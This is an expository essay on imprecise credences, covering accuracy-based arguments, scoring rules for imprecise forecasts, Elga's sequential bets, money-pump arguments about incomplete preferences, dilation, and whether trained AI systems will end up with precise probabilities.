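In 2019 Konek replied to the natural objection that a measure designed around a particular credal set can't count in favour of that set. He argued that accuracy arguments don't need one measure that supports every norm. Philosophers who give these arguments have usually shown that some reasonable measure, together with some plausible decision rule, supports the norm in question.

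He also pointed out that ordinary proper rules must be adjusted to how a forecaster values money before they encourage honest reports. Suppose a forecaster has £3 and values money logarithmically, so each extra pound matters less to her. If her credences in three possibilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and she has to pay the Brier penalty, her best report is about 0.14, 0.24 and 0.62.

This is only a partial answer, because Konek needs a separate reason for choosing the weights. His measures protect a different family of credences for each pair of weights, whereas the Brier score protects all coherent precise credences at once, so we can choose it without knowing what anyone believes. An agent's attitude to error could provide a reason for choosing the weights, but presumably that attitude stays the same from one question to the next.

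The range from 0.05 to 0.95 for the mystery coin is undominated only if λ is 19 times γ. With those weights, the same range dominates a credence of 0.5, even for a coin that the agent knows is fair. Evidence can move her range up or down, but the odds at its upper end are always 361 times the odds at its lower end. Builes and colleagues object that if an agent's values favour imprecision in this way, it is hard to explain why she should ever be precise. She could change the weights to suit what she knew about each coin, but then the evidence would determine her credences and the measure of accuracy would add nothing.

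### Accuracy relative to chance

In *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence*, Carr makes a similar complaint about Konek's view and develops a measure that does respond to evidence. Defenders of imprecise credences usually want a credal set to cover exactly the range of chances that the evidence leaves open. To get this result, Carr measures a credence by its distance from the proposition's chance instead of its truth value. Suppose an event has a 0.3 chance of happening, and it happens. Avital's credence was 0.3 and Ben's was 1. Ben was closer to the truth, but Hájek argues that in one sense Avital's credence was correct and Ben's was not.

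For each chance function that the evidence allows, Carr considers the penalties of the best and worst members of the agent's credal set. She then applies two tests in order:

1. Reject a state if some alternative's best member does at least as well under every possible chance function and better under one.
2. Among the states that remain, reject one if some alternative's worst member does at least as well under every possible chance function and better under one.

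Suppose that a coin's chance of heads could be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and that the penalty is the squared distance from the chance. A credence of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.09 if the chance is 0.2 or 0.8. It fails the first test because the range from 0.2 to 0.8 contains all three chances, so the best member of that range always has a penalty of zero. The range from 0 to 1 passes the first test but fails the second, because its worst member always has a larger penalty than the worst member of the narrower range. If the chance is 0.2 or 0.8, for example, the penalties are 0.64 and 0.36. But if the agent learns that the coin is fair, the only possible chance is 0.5, and only a credence of 0.5 passes both tests.

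Carr's method therefore gives the recommended answers for both coins, but the results depend on the order of the tests. If we applied the second test first, it would favour 0.5 over every imprecise state, because the worst member of a wide range is always further from the chance than 0.5 is. Carr chooses the order that gives the ranges defenders of imprecision want, so her argument won't persuade anyone who doubts those ranges. She doubts them herself, and offers the argument as one their defenders could use.

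Chances also change over time. Once someone has tossed a fair coin out of your sight, the chance of heads is already 0 or 1, so under the method your credence should be the range from 0 to 1, although 0.5 still seems right. If an oracle tells you that a fair coin will land heads, the chance before the toss is still 0.5, so following the method means ignoring the oracle. Carr responds by scoring credences against a whole sequence of chances at different times. Even if that works, the method covers only propositions that have chances. It also gives up the idea that accuracy is closeness to the truth, the basis of the accuracy argument for probabilism.

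### Guesses in place of scores

Builes and colleagues judge credences by the guesses they allow when an agent has to choose between options, rather than by scores. They build on an earlier proposal by Sophie Horowitz, a co-author of the paper. A guess is forbidden only if the agent is more confident in one of the alternatives. When the functions in an imprecise agent's credal set disagree about which of two options is more likely, she can therefore guess either.

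Suppose your credence in rain tomorrow is 0.4, and you have to guess either that it will rain or that a fair coin will land heads. You should guess heads. If you widened your credence to a range of 0.3 to 0.7 without any new evidence, you would be allowed to guess either. From your present point of view, this could only lead you to make the guess that is less likely to be true. Builes and colleagues prove that replacing a precise state with a set that contains it always permits some new guesses and never forbids an old one. They conclude that a precise agent who wants to guess correctly shouldn't make the change.

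Now suppose your credence in rain ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 and you are considering moving to exactly 0.4. You would have a reason not to move only if, under every function in your set, you should expect to guess worse after moving. That isn't true under the function that gives rain 0.4, so you are free to sharpen. You are also free to stay as you are, because under the functions that make rain more likely than heads, giving up the guess of rain has no expected advantage.

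This asymmetry blocks an unreasonable way of changing one's mind. In an example from the paper, Delia's evidence supports a credence of 0.1 in life on other planets, but she would enjoy believing in it. Under one way of extending ordinary scores to sets, she may widen her credence to a range of 0 to 1 and then sharpen it to 0.9. Under the guessing framework, she may not widen it. But an agent who already has the range from 0 to 1 may still adopt 0.9 without any evidence. Builes and colleagues accept this consequence and suggest that it might help against scepticism, since an agent with no evidence that perception is reliable could rationally come to trust it.

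The argument assumes that the agent has to guess, much as de Finetti assumed that an agent has to name a single price. Builes and colleagues consider letting agents abstain. But if you could abstain, you might refuse to guess between snow in New York in July and snow there in September, since both are very unlikely. Your guesses would then no longer show that you think September likelier, and you would have no accuracy-based reason to keep your exact credences. This is a good reason to force guesses when testing precise credences, but forcing them makes the test less suitable for imprecise credences, which are partly a way of withholding judgment.

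Updating a single probability function on new evidence never turns it into a set of functions. So if Builes and colleagues are right, a rational agent that sometimes sharpened its credences arbitrarily would become more precise over time, though their argument gives it no reason to start sharpening them.

### Telling the forecaster how the forecast will be used

Some machine-learning researchers want systems to output sets of probabilities when the data are poor, so they need a way to reward honest imprecise forecasts. Singh and colleagues first consider ordinary scoring rules under which an honest report has at least as good an expected score as any other report, according to every probability function in the forecaster's credal set. They prove that any such rule gives every forecast the same score, so it cannot reward honesty.

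The range from 0 to 1 shows why. It includes both certainty of rain and certainty of no rain, so honesty is best for a forecaster with that range only if "0 to 1" scores at least as well as any other report, whether or not it rains. But honesty must also be best for a forecaster with a credence of 0.6. She thinks both outcomes are possible, so if "0 to 1" scored better than "0.6" in either one, she would expect to gain by reporting it. The two reports must therefore always score the same. The same argument applies to every other forecast that doesn't rule out either outcome.

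Singh and colleagues trace the problem to the forecaster's indecision when the functions in her set disagree. They propose that the decision-maker who will use the forecast announce a rule for combining the functions, such as averaging them or considering only the worst case. The decision-maker then pays the forecaster a share of whatever the decision earns, and the forecaster uses the announced rule to evaluate what she stands to earn.

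Under this arrangement, an honest report is never worse than any other, but it isn't always strictly better. If the decision-maker averages the two ends of a range, a forecaster who believes 0.5 to 0.7 could report 0.6 and the decision would be the same. Singh and colleagues prove that such ties remain under any known rule that respects the unanimous preferences of the functions, and note that this includes the kind of weighting of best and worst cases that Konek uses.

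Their solution is for the decision-maker to choose the rule at random after receiving the report. He tells the forecaster in advance only how likely he is to choose each way of weighting the functions. Suppose he must announce a probability of rain and will receive a Brier penalty for it. If he puts all the weight on the lower end of the range, an honest report of 0.5 to 0.7 leads him to announce 0.5. A report of 0.6 leads him to announce 0.6, which raises the expected penalty by 0.01 when the forecaster applies the same weighting to her own beliefs. The increase is the same if he puts all the weight on the upper end. As long as every weighting has some chance of selection, the forecaster does best on average only by reporting her true range.

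The method requires a decision in which different probabilities call for different actions, and a forecaster willing to let someone else's rule resolve her indecision. It can then reward her for honestly reporting an imprecise belief, but it doesn't show that the belief was more accurate than a precise one.

Schervish and colleagues use an ordinary strictly proper rule, but ask for every forecast that the agent would be willing to give. The answer depends on how she makes choices. Suppose her credal set contains only the probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and the rule is the Brier score:

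- If she allows any forecast that is best according to some function in the set, she will give 0.3 or 0.7.
- If she allows any forecast to which no single alternative is better according to every function, she will give any number from 0.3 to 0.7.
- If she chooses the forecast with the best worst-case expected score, she will give only 0.5.

In the last case, her forecast is the same as that of an agent with an exact credence of 0.5.

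### Forecasts for an unknown purpose

A forecaster often doesn't know what decisions people will base on her forecast. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, show that an imprecise forecast can then have an advantage. They assume that the data come from several probability distributions, like tosses of coins with different biases. A user receives a forecast, which may be a set of probabilities, and chooses the action whose worst expected loss under those probabilities is lowest. They judge the forecast by the worst expected loss of that action under any of the true distributions.

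By this standard, no forecast does better than the full set of true distributions. If the forecaster knows the user's loss function, however, a precise forecast often does equally well. This forecast is the probability, among the true distributions and their mixtures, that makes the user's decision hardest. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that it is optimal if it recommends a unique action. But the right precise forecast depends on the loss function. They also prove that the full set does strictly better than any forecast not equivalent to it under some loss function.

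Suppose that the chance of rain varies from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the day. A farmer will lose $10 if it rains, unless she pays $6 to protect her hay. A gardener will lose $10 if it stays dry, unless he pays $6 for watering. If they receive the full range as their forecast, each faces a worst-case expected loss of $7 without paying, so both pay the $6. If they receive an exact number instead, the farmer will pay only if it is above 0.6, and the gardener only if it is below 0.4. No exact forecast can lead both of them to pay, even though paying has the better worst case for each.

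The advantage depends on judging forecasts by the worst case. If the chance of rain averages 0.5, going without protection costs each of them an average of $5 a day, less than the $6 that protection costs. And if one person faced both decisions, buying both kinds of protection would cost her $12, while going without either would cost exactly $10 whatever the weather. She could avoid wasting the extra $2 by considering the two decisions together, as Bradley's cautious bettor does, but only if she saw both decisions in time.

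Fröhlich and Williamson also find that an optimal forecast need not be calibrated. They generalise calibration to mean that the losses a user expects given the forecast match the actual losses. The goals of calibration and a good score go together for precise probabilities but can conflict for imprecise ones.

### Whether accuracy favours precision

Konek's measures avoid the results of Berger and Das by allowing an imprecise state to dominate a precise one. For a single coin toss, if false judgments and omissions have equal weight, every imprecise credence has a precise alternative that is sure to be more accurate. If false judgments have more weight, every precise credence except 0 and 1 is dominated by an imprecise one. Accuracy therefore supports step 1 only if everyone ought to weight the two errors equally.

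The best argument for equal weights is the one Joyce used to defend strict propriety. Someone who knows that a coin is fair should have a credence of 0.5, and a measure that gives more weight to false judgments rules this out. But a defender of imprecise credences can reply that equal weights rule out the right belief about the mystery coin. Both sides choose a measure of accuracy by first judging which beliefs are reasonable, so the measure can't settle which side is right.

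## Can an agent with imprecise credences be exploited over a series of choices?

The betting arguments so far don't rule out imprecise credences, partly because the agent can decline a bet or assess several bets as one package. Neither defence obviously works when the choices come one at a time. Elga's argument for step 1 relies on such a case, and the related money-pump argument aims to show that anyone with gaps in their preferences can lose money in small steps. To assess either argument, we need to know how an agent with a credal set chooses.

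### Three choice rules

Suppose an agent's credence in H ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, and it values every dollar equally. It can have a ticket that pays $10 if H is true, a ticket that pays $10 if H is false, or $4.50 in cash. Each ticket has an expected value between $3 and $7, and when one is worth $3 the other is worth $7. The three best-known rules give different advice:

- **Maximality** permits any option to which no single alternative is preferred by every function in the credal set. It permits all three options here.
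- **E-admissibility** permits an option only if at least one function in the set ranks it as best, or tied for best. It permits either ticket but not the cash, which would be best only if the probability of H were both at most 0.45 and at least 0.55. Levi's own rule adds further conditions that depend on the agent's values.
- **Maximising the worst-case expectation** means choosing the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The agent takes the cash, because $4.50 is more than $3.

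Now suppose that, as with the mystery coin, the agent prefers one option to another only when every function agrees. It has no preference between the first ticket and $5 in cash, and raising the cash to $5.50 doesn't give it one. Its preferences therefore violate completeness, the axiom that of any two options an agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. The agent knows exactly how much it values each prize, so the incompleteness comes entirely from its credences. *The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau 2006) starts from preferences instead. It drops completeness from a standard set of axioms for expected utility, strengthens one of the others, and shows that a set of paired probability and utility functions then represents the agent's preferences.

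The worst-case rule can compare any two options, since it gives each a single number, but it departs from expected utility in another way. Under this rule each ticket is worth $3, but tossing a fair coin to decide which ticket to take is worth $5, because the expected value of the toss is $5 whatever the probability of H.

### Elga's two bets

Elga imagines someone who offers an agent two bets, one immediately after the other:

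- **Bet A:** lose $10 if H is true, win $15 if it is false.
- **Bet B:** win $15 if H is true, lose $10 if it is false.

The agent knows in advance that both offers are coming, cares only about money, and won't change its opinion about H in the meantime. If it takes both bets, it wins $5 for certain, and if it refuses both, it wins nothing.

For an agent with a precise credence *p* in H, Bet A is worth 15 − 25*p* dollars and Bet B is worth 25*p* − 10. It wants Bet A if *p* is below 0.6 and Bet B if *p* is above 0.4. Every value of *p* meets at least one condition, so a precise agent always takes at least one bet. If the agent's credence ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, each bet is worth between −$2.50 and $7.50. If it considers the bets one at a time, both maximality and E-admissibility permit it to refuse each. It may therefore get nothing, when taking both bets would have guaranteed it $5. Elga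 notes that a suitable pair of bets exists for any imprecise credence.

The agent misses a gain by refusing both bets, but nobody profits from the refusals, so this is not a Dutch book. Elga's main premise is that no perfectly rational agent would refuse both, and he admits he has no further argument for anyone who disagrees. Levi, who did disagree, thought that an agent has no duty to choose by the same probability function on every occasion, and that requiring this would impose "an excessive rigidity" on its judgments. Seidenfeld, discussing a similar case, recalled hearing that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet at favourable odds. Seidenfeld couldn't say whether such an agent was a coward, but he was sure that "cowards may be rational".

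Levi's view is reasonable when the two offers are unrelated, or when the second comes as a surprise. It is harder to accept here, because the agent can see in advance that refusing both bets is worse than taking both, whether or not H is true.

### Elga's survey of the ways out

A defender of imprecise credences who agrees that refusing both bets is irrational needs a rule against refusing both. One candidate is to bet according to the midpoint of the credence range, which here is 0.5. Each bet is then worth $2.50, so the agent takes both. Elga objects that if the evidence is too unclear to fix an exact credence, it would be strange for it to fix an exact price for every bet. This objection works against anyone who thinks rationality requires using the midpoint, but an agent could still use it as a convenient habit.

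The worst-case rule also works if the agent looks ahead. If it has already taken Bet A, adding Bet B guarantees $5, while keeping Bet A alone could be worth as little as −$2.50, so it will take Bet B. If it has refused Bet A, it will also refuse Bet B, whose worst-case value is −$2.50. So at the start it is choosing between $5 and nothing, and it takes Bet A. Elga originally included this rule among those that fail, but he withdrew the claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, crediting Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich with the correction.

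Elga's other three candidates make the second choice depend on the first. Under one of them, narrowing, an agent that acts drops from its credal set every function that doesn't support the action. Refusing Bet A would cut the range from 0.3–0.7 to 0.6–0.7, and the agent would then want Bet B. Elga replies that actions of this kind aren't evidence. Under narrowing, someone unsure about the weather would become confident of rain by putting on a poncho, even though she knows that her choice of clothes isn't evidence about the weather. This objection seems decisive against narrowing as an account of belief.

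On the planning proposal, an agent that refuses Bet A plans to take Bet B and then follows the plan, without changing its beliefs. Elga objects with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, she refuses Bet A and is then offered Bet B. In another, she is offered only Bet B. Her beliefs and the consequences of each choice are the same in both situations. Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to take Bet B in the first situation while leaving her free to refuse it in the second. He thinks a rule against breaking plans is no better than a rule against breaking mirrors if breaking a plan doesn't affect anything she cares about.

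The third proposal assesses sequences of choices as well as single choices. On this view, each refusal is rational, but the sequence of two refusals isn't. Elga thinks the case of Sally refutes this too. A more practical problem is that Sally can only make one choice at a time. When she considers Bet B, a verdict on the whole sequence helps her only if she takes her earlier refusal into account, and doing that is much the same as following a plan.

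Planning is the most promising of the three. Sally has no preference between taking Bet B and refusing it, so taking it because she planned to doesn't go against her preferences. Elga objects that rationality doesn't require her to keep to the plan. He may be right, but that doesn't show that her credences will lose her money. If she keeps to the plan, she never misses the certain $5, and her credence in H can stay imprecise.

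Bradley and Steele (2014) also argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that an agent with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they further argue that Elga's argument, if it worked, would also show that no two goods are ever incommensurable. Someone who can't rank a career in law against one in music can face a series of offers with the same structure, and few people would conclude that she must be able to rank the two careers.

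### A money pump for incomplete preferences

An agent that refuses both of Elga's bets only misses a gain. The money pump against completeness is more threatening because the agent loses something it had. The agent prefers $5.50 in cash (A+) to $5 in cash (A), but has no preference between either of them and the $10 ticket on H (B). It starts with A+, trades it for B, and then trades B for A. It has lost 50 cents without ever accepting anything it considered worse than what it held.

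In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, replies that the agent's preferences permit these trades but don't force it to make them. He proposes a policy of never choosing anything the agent considers worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up $5.50, the agent won't accept $5, so it keeps the ticket.

Thornley argues that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, as long as those preferences are transitive and the agent knows what offers are coming and can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent has turned down X, and the policy now forbids Y because Y is worse than X. The policy would go against the agent's preferences only if the remaining option, Z, were worse than Y. But then Z would be worse than X too, so the agent would have foreseen that turning down X could lead only to something worse, and would not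 have turned X down.

Suppose an agent refuses to sell a lottery ticket for $5 because it values the ticket more highly, and the ticket loses. Someone then offers $4 for the worthless ticket. The original policy forbids the trade, because $4 is worse than the $5 that the agent turned down. When a commenter raised a case like this, Thornley restricted the policy to situations in which the agent has resolved no uncertainty since its earlier choice.

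A simpler policy, which Thornley attributes to the AI researcher John Wentworth, is to trade only for something one strictly prefers. An agent that follows it also avoids the money pump, since it never gives up its $5.50. But suppose the agent starts with $5 and can trade that for the ticket, and then the ticket for $5.50. It will refuse the first trade and miss out on the extra 50 cents, much as Elga's agent misses out on the $5.

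### Gustafsson's longer pump

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, agrees that the short pump is an unreliable way to take anyone's money, because the agent may simply keep the ticket. He uses it to argue for a principle of caution:

1. Making both trades is irrational, because the agent pays for something it could have kept for free.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices is irrational.
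3. The second choice can't be the irrational one. Only the options still available matter, and the agent has no preference between the ticket and $5.
4. So the first choice is irrational. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent later does, so the first trade is irrational even if the agent would have refused the second.

Under this principle, an agent should keep what it has instead of moving to a choice where its preferences would permit it to take something worse. This protects the agent from the short pump, but Gustafsson constructs a longer one in which following the principle works against the agent. Suppose the agent holds $5.50 and knows that it will get up to four offers. The offers end as soon as it accepts one, and if it declines them all it keeps its $5.50.

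| Offer | In exchange for its $5.50, the agent gets |
|---|---|
| First | $5.40 |
| Second | $5.30 |
| Third | The $10 ticket on H |
| Fourth | The same ticket, less 10 cents |

The agent reasons backwards. It might accept the fourth offer, since it has no preference between the reduced ticket and $5.50. Being cautious, it would therefore take the full ticket at the third offer. The second offer is then effectively a choice between $5.30 and the full ticket, and the agent might take either. Because declining the first offer might leave it with $5.30, the cautious agent takes $5.40. So it pays 10 cents to avoid three further offers that it could have declined for free.

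An agent with Thornley's policy doesn't need this caution. It can decline the first offer without risk because it knows that if it declines the full ticket it won't accept the reduced one, and that if it declines $5.40 it won't accept $5.30. Gustafsson considers a similar approach, in which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. He grants that his argument would fail if rationality required this, but he denies that it does. He sees nothing irrational in accepting the reduced ticket at the fourth offer, because the full ticket is no longer available by then and the agent's earlier chance to get it is a sunk cost.

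Gustafsson may be right about that, but it isn't enough to establish his conclusion. His principle applies even to an agent that is certain it will decline the fourth offer, and such an agent seems to have no reason for caution. A commenter on Thornley's essay adds that the principle treats options the agent can't compare as if they were equally good. If the agent valued the full ticket and $5.50 exactly equally, even a tiny chance of ending up with the reduced ticket would be a reason to take the full one, but that chance needn't settle the choice if the agent can't compare them.

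Thornley also points out that Gustafsson aims to show what rationality requires, while the writers on AI want to predict what agents will do. They therefore need the premise about sunk costs to be a prediction that advanced agents will ignore options they can no longer reach. But an agent that takes those options into account keeps its money, so the threat of losing money gives it no reason to start ignoring them.

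### Petersen's results

Thornley's argument concerns small examples. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves more general results for a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent considers the plans still open to it and rules out any that are worse than another. It may follow any remaining plan unless, at some earlier point, that plan was worse than another that was acceptable then. This last condition only decides between plans that the agent ranks equally or doesn't rank, so it never requires the agent to choose against its preferences. In Elga's case, refusing both bets was worse than taking both from the start, so an agent that has refused Bet A must take Bet B.

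Petersen shows that an agent following this rule never settles on a plan when another available plan was better, so it neither accepts a sure loss nor passes up a sure gain. When the agent knows all its options and their outcomes, this holds whether it picks the best-looking plan afresh at each step or reasons backwards from what it expects to do later. The result also holds under uncertainty for agents that reason backwards. The ordinary version of the rule, without the memory of earlier options, isn't enough to protect these agents.

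To simplify the proofs, Petersen assumes that the agent's beliefs are precise and that its gaps come from its values. The reasoning about Elga's bets also applies to imprecise credences, because the agent learns nothing between the two offers. When an agent does learn something between offers, imprecise credences create a complication that precise ones don't.

One commenter on Petersen's article objects that once an agent that remembers its choices has picked a plan, it acts from then on like an agent with complete preferences that favour that plan. Petersen already discusses this worry in the article, using the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay. He also proves that when new options appear unexpectedly, there is a limit to how far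 past choices can close the gaps in the agent's preferences. If the agent can compare options within each of several groups but not between groups, its choice will always be arbitrary among at least as many options as there are groups.

### Thornley's charge and his critics' answer

Thornley's essay addresses more than the money pump. Omohundro, Yudkowsky and others had cited theorems as showing that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards than some available alternative. Thornley went through these theorems and argued that none of them shows this.

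The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity and two others. Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem are of the same type. Cox's theorem shows that degrees of belief meeting certain conditions behave like probabilities. None of these four theorems is about losses. The Dutch-book theorem is about sure losses, but it constrains credences, not preferences in general. The complete class theorem comes closest to linking losses to preferences in general, since it shows that a policy avoids being dominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some probability function that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent already has complete preferences over what it does in each circumstance.

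Many readers objected to the title. Habryka thought the theorems were plainly about coherence. He compared the essay to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions sometimes fail. He also found completeness a reasonable assumption and asked for a concrete example of a powerful and useful system that lacked it. Another commenter offered a money pump as the missing theorem. Whenever the agent couldn't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction completed the pump, and the agent presumably wouldn't object because it had no preference. Thornley's policy answers this, because an agent without a preference can still decline the swap.

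A better objection, from commenters including Charlie Steiner, is that decision theory concerns behaviour, and an agent that remembers its choices and sticks to them behaves like one with complete preferences. Thornley answers that we can't predict behaviour without first saying what the agent's preferences are about. An agent that pays to trade vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but not if it cares about the sequence of trades. Once we have specified what an agent's preferences are about, gaps in those preferences can show up in its choices. For example, it might decline to trade A for B, and also decline to trade A for a slightly improved B.

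The dispute about the title is mostly verbal, and Thornley is right that the cited theorems don't show that incomplete preferences lead to losses. But his reply to the complete class theorem works less well for imprecise credences than for incomplete values. An agent that values money exactly can say how much each policy would earn it in each circumstance, even if it has no exact credence in any of them, and that is all the theorem requires. So if such an agent can plan all its choices at once and can randomise, any plan that isn't dominated is one that some precise agent could also have chosen.

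Elga's bets illustrate this. Three plans avoid the mistake of refusing both bets. Taking only Bet A is best for an agent whose credence in H is at most 0.4, taking both is best if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and taking only Bet B is best if it is at least 0.6. An imprecise agent that follows any of these plans therefore behaves as if it had a sharp credence. Maximality doesn't always guarantee such behavior, since in the earlier example it permits taking the $4.50, which no function ranks as best. But if the agent can also toss a fair coin to choose between the two tickets, that option is worth $5 under every function, and maximality then rules out the $4.50.

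The as-if reading of the forecast therefore has some support outside forced bets, in any series of choices that the agent can foresee as a whole. But as with forced bets, the sharp credence that fits the agent's choices depends on an arbitrary pick, which the agent could make differently next time.

### Learning that widens a credence

When an agent has imprecise credences, new evidence can replace a single number with a range, which statisticians call dilation. The philosopher Roger White brought dilation to wide attention in 2010 with a puzzle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Suppose you know nothing about a proposition X. Someone who knows whether X is true paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. He writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. He then tosses the coin, and it lands with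 "X" facing up.

Before you looked, your credence in heads was 0.5. Now you know that the coin landed heads if and only if X is true, so your credence in heads must equal your credence in X, which ranges from 0 to 1. If you had seen "not X" instead, your credence in heads would have to equal your credence in not-X, which has the same range. So you knew before looking that your credence would widen whatever you saw.

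White argued that this is irrational because, if you know what your credence will be after you learn something and you expect to reach it by a reasonable process, you should have that credence already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that seeing "X" and seeing "not X" lead to different belief states that happen to have the same range for heads. If a function gives X a high probability, seeing "X" raises its probability for heads and seeing "not X" lowers it. If it gives X a low probability, the reverse happens. Each function's probability for heads before the toss is the average of the two values it might have afterwards, as it should be. Similarly, people with different precise credences in X would all start at 0.5 for heads and disagree after seeing "X" or "not X", without anyone having made a mistake.

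That is a good defence of the beliefs, but dilation also affects choices. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent with precise credences never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it decides. Suppose your credence in X ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, and you can bet on heads, winning $15 if you are right and losing $10 if you are wrong. Before you look, the bet is worth $2.50. Afterwards, your credence in heads ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, and the bet is worth between −$2.50 and $7.50. If you follow the worst-case rule, you will refuse it. You can foresee this, so you would refuse a free look at the coin and would pay up to $2.50 to avoid one. In his errata, Elga mentions this kind of result as a surprising consequence of the worst-case rule, which escapes his original argument.

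This is odd because looking doesn't lower the expected gain under any function in your credal set. A precise agent with a credence of 0.7 in X would take the bet on seeing "X" and refuse it on seeing "not X", which raises its expected gain from $2.50 to $3.75. A precise agent with a credence of 0.5 would take the bet either way and lose nothing by looking.

Planning helps here only under some choice rules. Before you look, every function assigns an expected value of $2.50 to taking the bet whatever you see, and zero to refusing it whatever you see. Under maximality, you have no preference about the bet once you have looked, so you can carry out a plan to take it without going against your preferences. But under the worst-case rule, you will prefer to refuse the bet once you have looked, so you can keep to the plan only by overriding that preference.

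You also have to make the plan before you look at the coin. If you decide only after seeing "X", you can refuse the bet on the grounds that you would have taken it on seeing "not X", a plan that is better than all the others according to some functions in your set. But if you had seen "not X", you could have refused the bet on the grounds that you would have taken it on seeing "X". Remembering the options you have turned down doesn't prevent this, because you see only one side of the coin.

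## From a norm of rationality to a forecast about trained systems

Even if rationality required precise credences, we could conclude nothing about advanced AI unless capable systems came to meet that requirement, as step 2 of the argument predicts. Omohundro and Yudkowsky expected the threat of exploitation to make systems meet it. Training could also do this, since developers often reward systems for giving accurate probabilities.

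### Bales on exploitation

Bales considers whether the threat of exploitation will make artificial general intelligence (AGI) behave as if it were maximising expected utility. By AGI he means systems whose cognitive abilities are at least roughly comparable to ours. He divides the argument into three premises:

- **Exploitability.** If an agent violates any of the four standard axioms of expected utility theory, someone could lead it through a series of trades to a certain loss.
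- **Avoidance.** AGI won't be exploitable in this way.
- **Informativeness.** Knowing that AGI behaves as if it were maximising expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

Bales rejects all three. The exploitability argument fails because nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss for an agent that violates the continuity axiom. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of some outcome and also pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of it, which is strange but not a certain loss. Bales accepts the money pump against agents that violate completeness, as agents with imprecise credences do. If Thornley and Petersen are right, that money pump fails too.

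The theory is uninformative on its own because any behaviour maximises some utility function. The agent that traded vanilla, strawberry and chocolate in a circle, for example, may care about the sequence of trades rather than have cyclic preferences. Bales concludes that the theory makes predictions only if we already know something about what the system values. The same is true of credences, because an agent that accepts a bet at poor odds may be confident of winning or may want the prize very much.

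Avoidance is the premise closest to step 2, and there are good reasons to believe it. People will work hard to make AI systems competent. Developers and markets will keep the most capable systems and drop the others, and AI systems will help improve their successors. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, these pressures should make systems less exploitable.

Bales replies that immunity to exploitation is less useful than it seems and harder to achieve. A flaw in an agent's preferences harms the agent only if someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and can offer the right trades. Such a person could usually cheat or threaten the agent instead, or take advantage of better information, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect the agent from any of these. Teaching the system about finance might protect it better than spending the same effort on removing the flaw. Maximising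 expected utility over a detailed description of the world is also computationally intractable.

A system that designs its own successor may have a further reason to leave a flaw uncorrected. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor with consistent preferences might pay to trade C for A, which the original system considers worse.

Successful institutions keep flaws of this kind. Suppose two of a company's three directors prefer X to Y, a different two prefer Y to Z, and a third pair prefer Z to X. Majority voting then gives the board cyclic preferences, but companies that vote this way survive in competitive markets.

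Bales thinks it is reasonable to make the weaker prediction that optimisation will probably push AGI towards unexploitable behaviour, especially in situations it encounters often or that people are likely to take advantage of. But this gives little reason to expect precise credences, because an agent with imprecise credences can avoid guaranteed losses by planning.

Limits on memory and computation may be a better reason to expect precision. A single probability function takes less of both than a set of them, and planning with a set adds to the work. Jesse Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni discuss this kind of planning in *Winning isn't enough* (2024). Replying to a reader, one of them agrees that an agent can't just work out afresh at each step which plans its credal set permits. It also has to rule out plans that were worse than some alternative from its earlier point of view, which takes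 extra computation. A developer might therefore build a system with a single probability function to save memory and computation, whether or not rationality required it.

### Scoring rules as training signals

Language models produce precise probabilities from the start. A model learns to predict the next token of a text, which is a word or part of a word. Its final step gives each possible token a positive number, and these numbers add up to 1. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the number given to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that number was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01.

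Language models are pretrained with the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, so training rewards a model for matching the frequencies in the text. But the model's design makes its output exact and coherent even before training begins. The output is also a distribution over words, so the probability that "heads" follows "the coin landed" depends on how people write about coins, and need not be the model's credence in heads.

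Developers usually then train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers. A common reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, regardless of the model's stated confidence. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that this will make models overconfident, because the reward measures accuracy and is not a proper scoring rule.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty to a reward for correctness. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The model gave an answer and a confidence *q*, and received 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer was right and −*q*² if it was wrong. Calibration error is roughly the average gap between the model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that were right. Training on correctness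 alone gave 63.0 percent accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37. Training with the Brier penalty gave 62.1 percent accuracy and a calibration error of 0.03.

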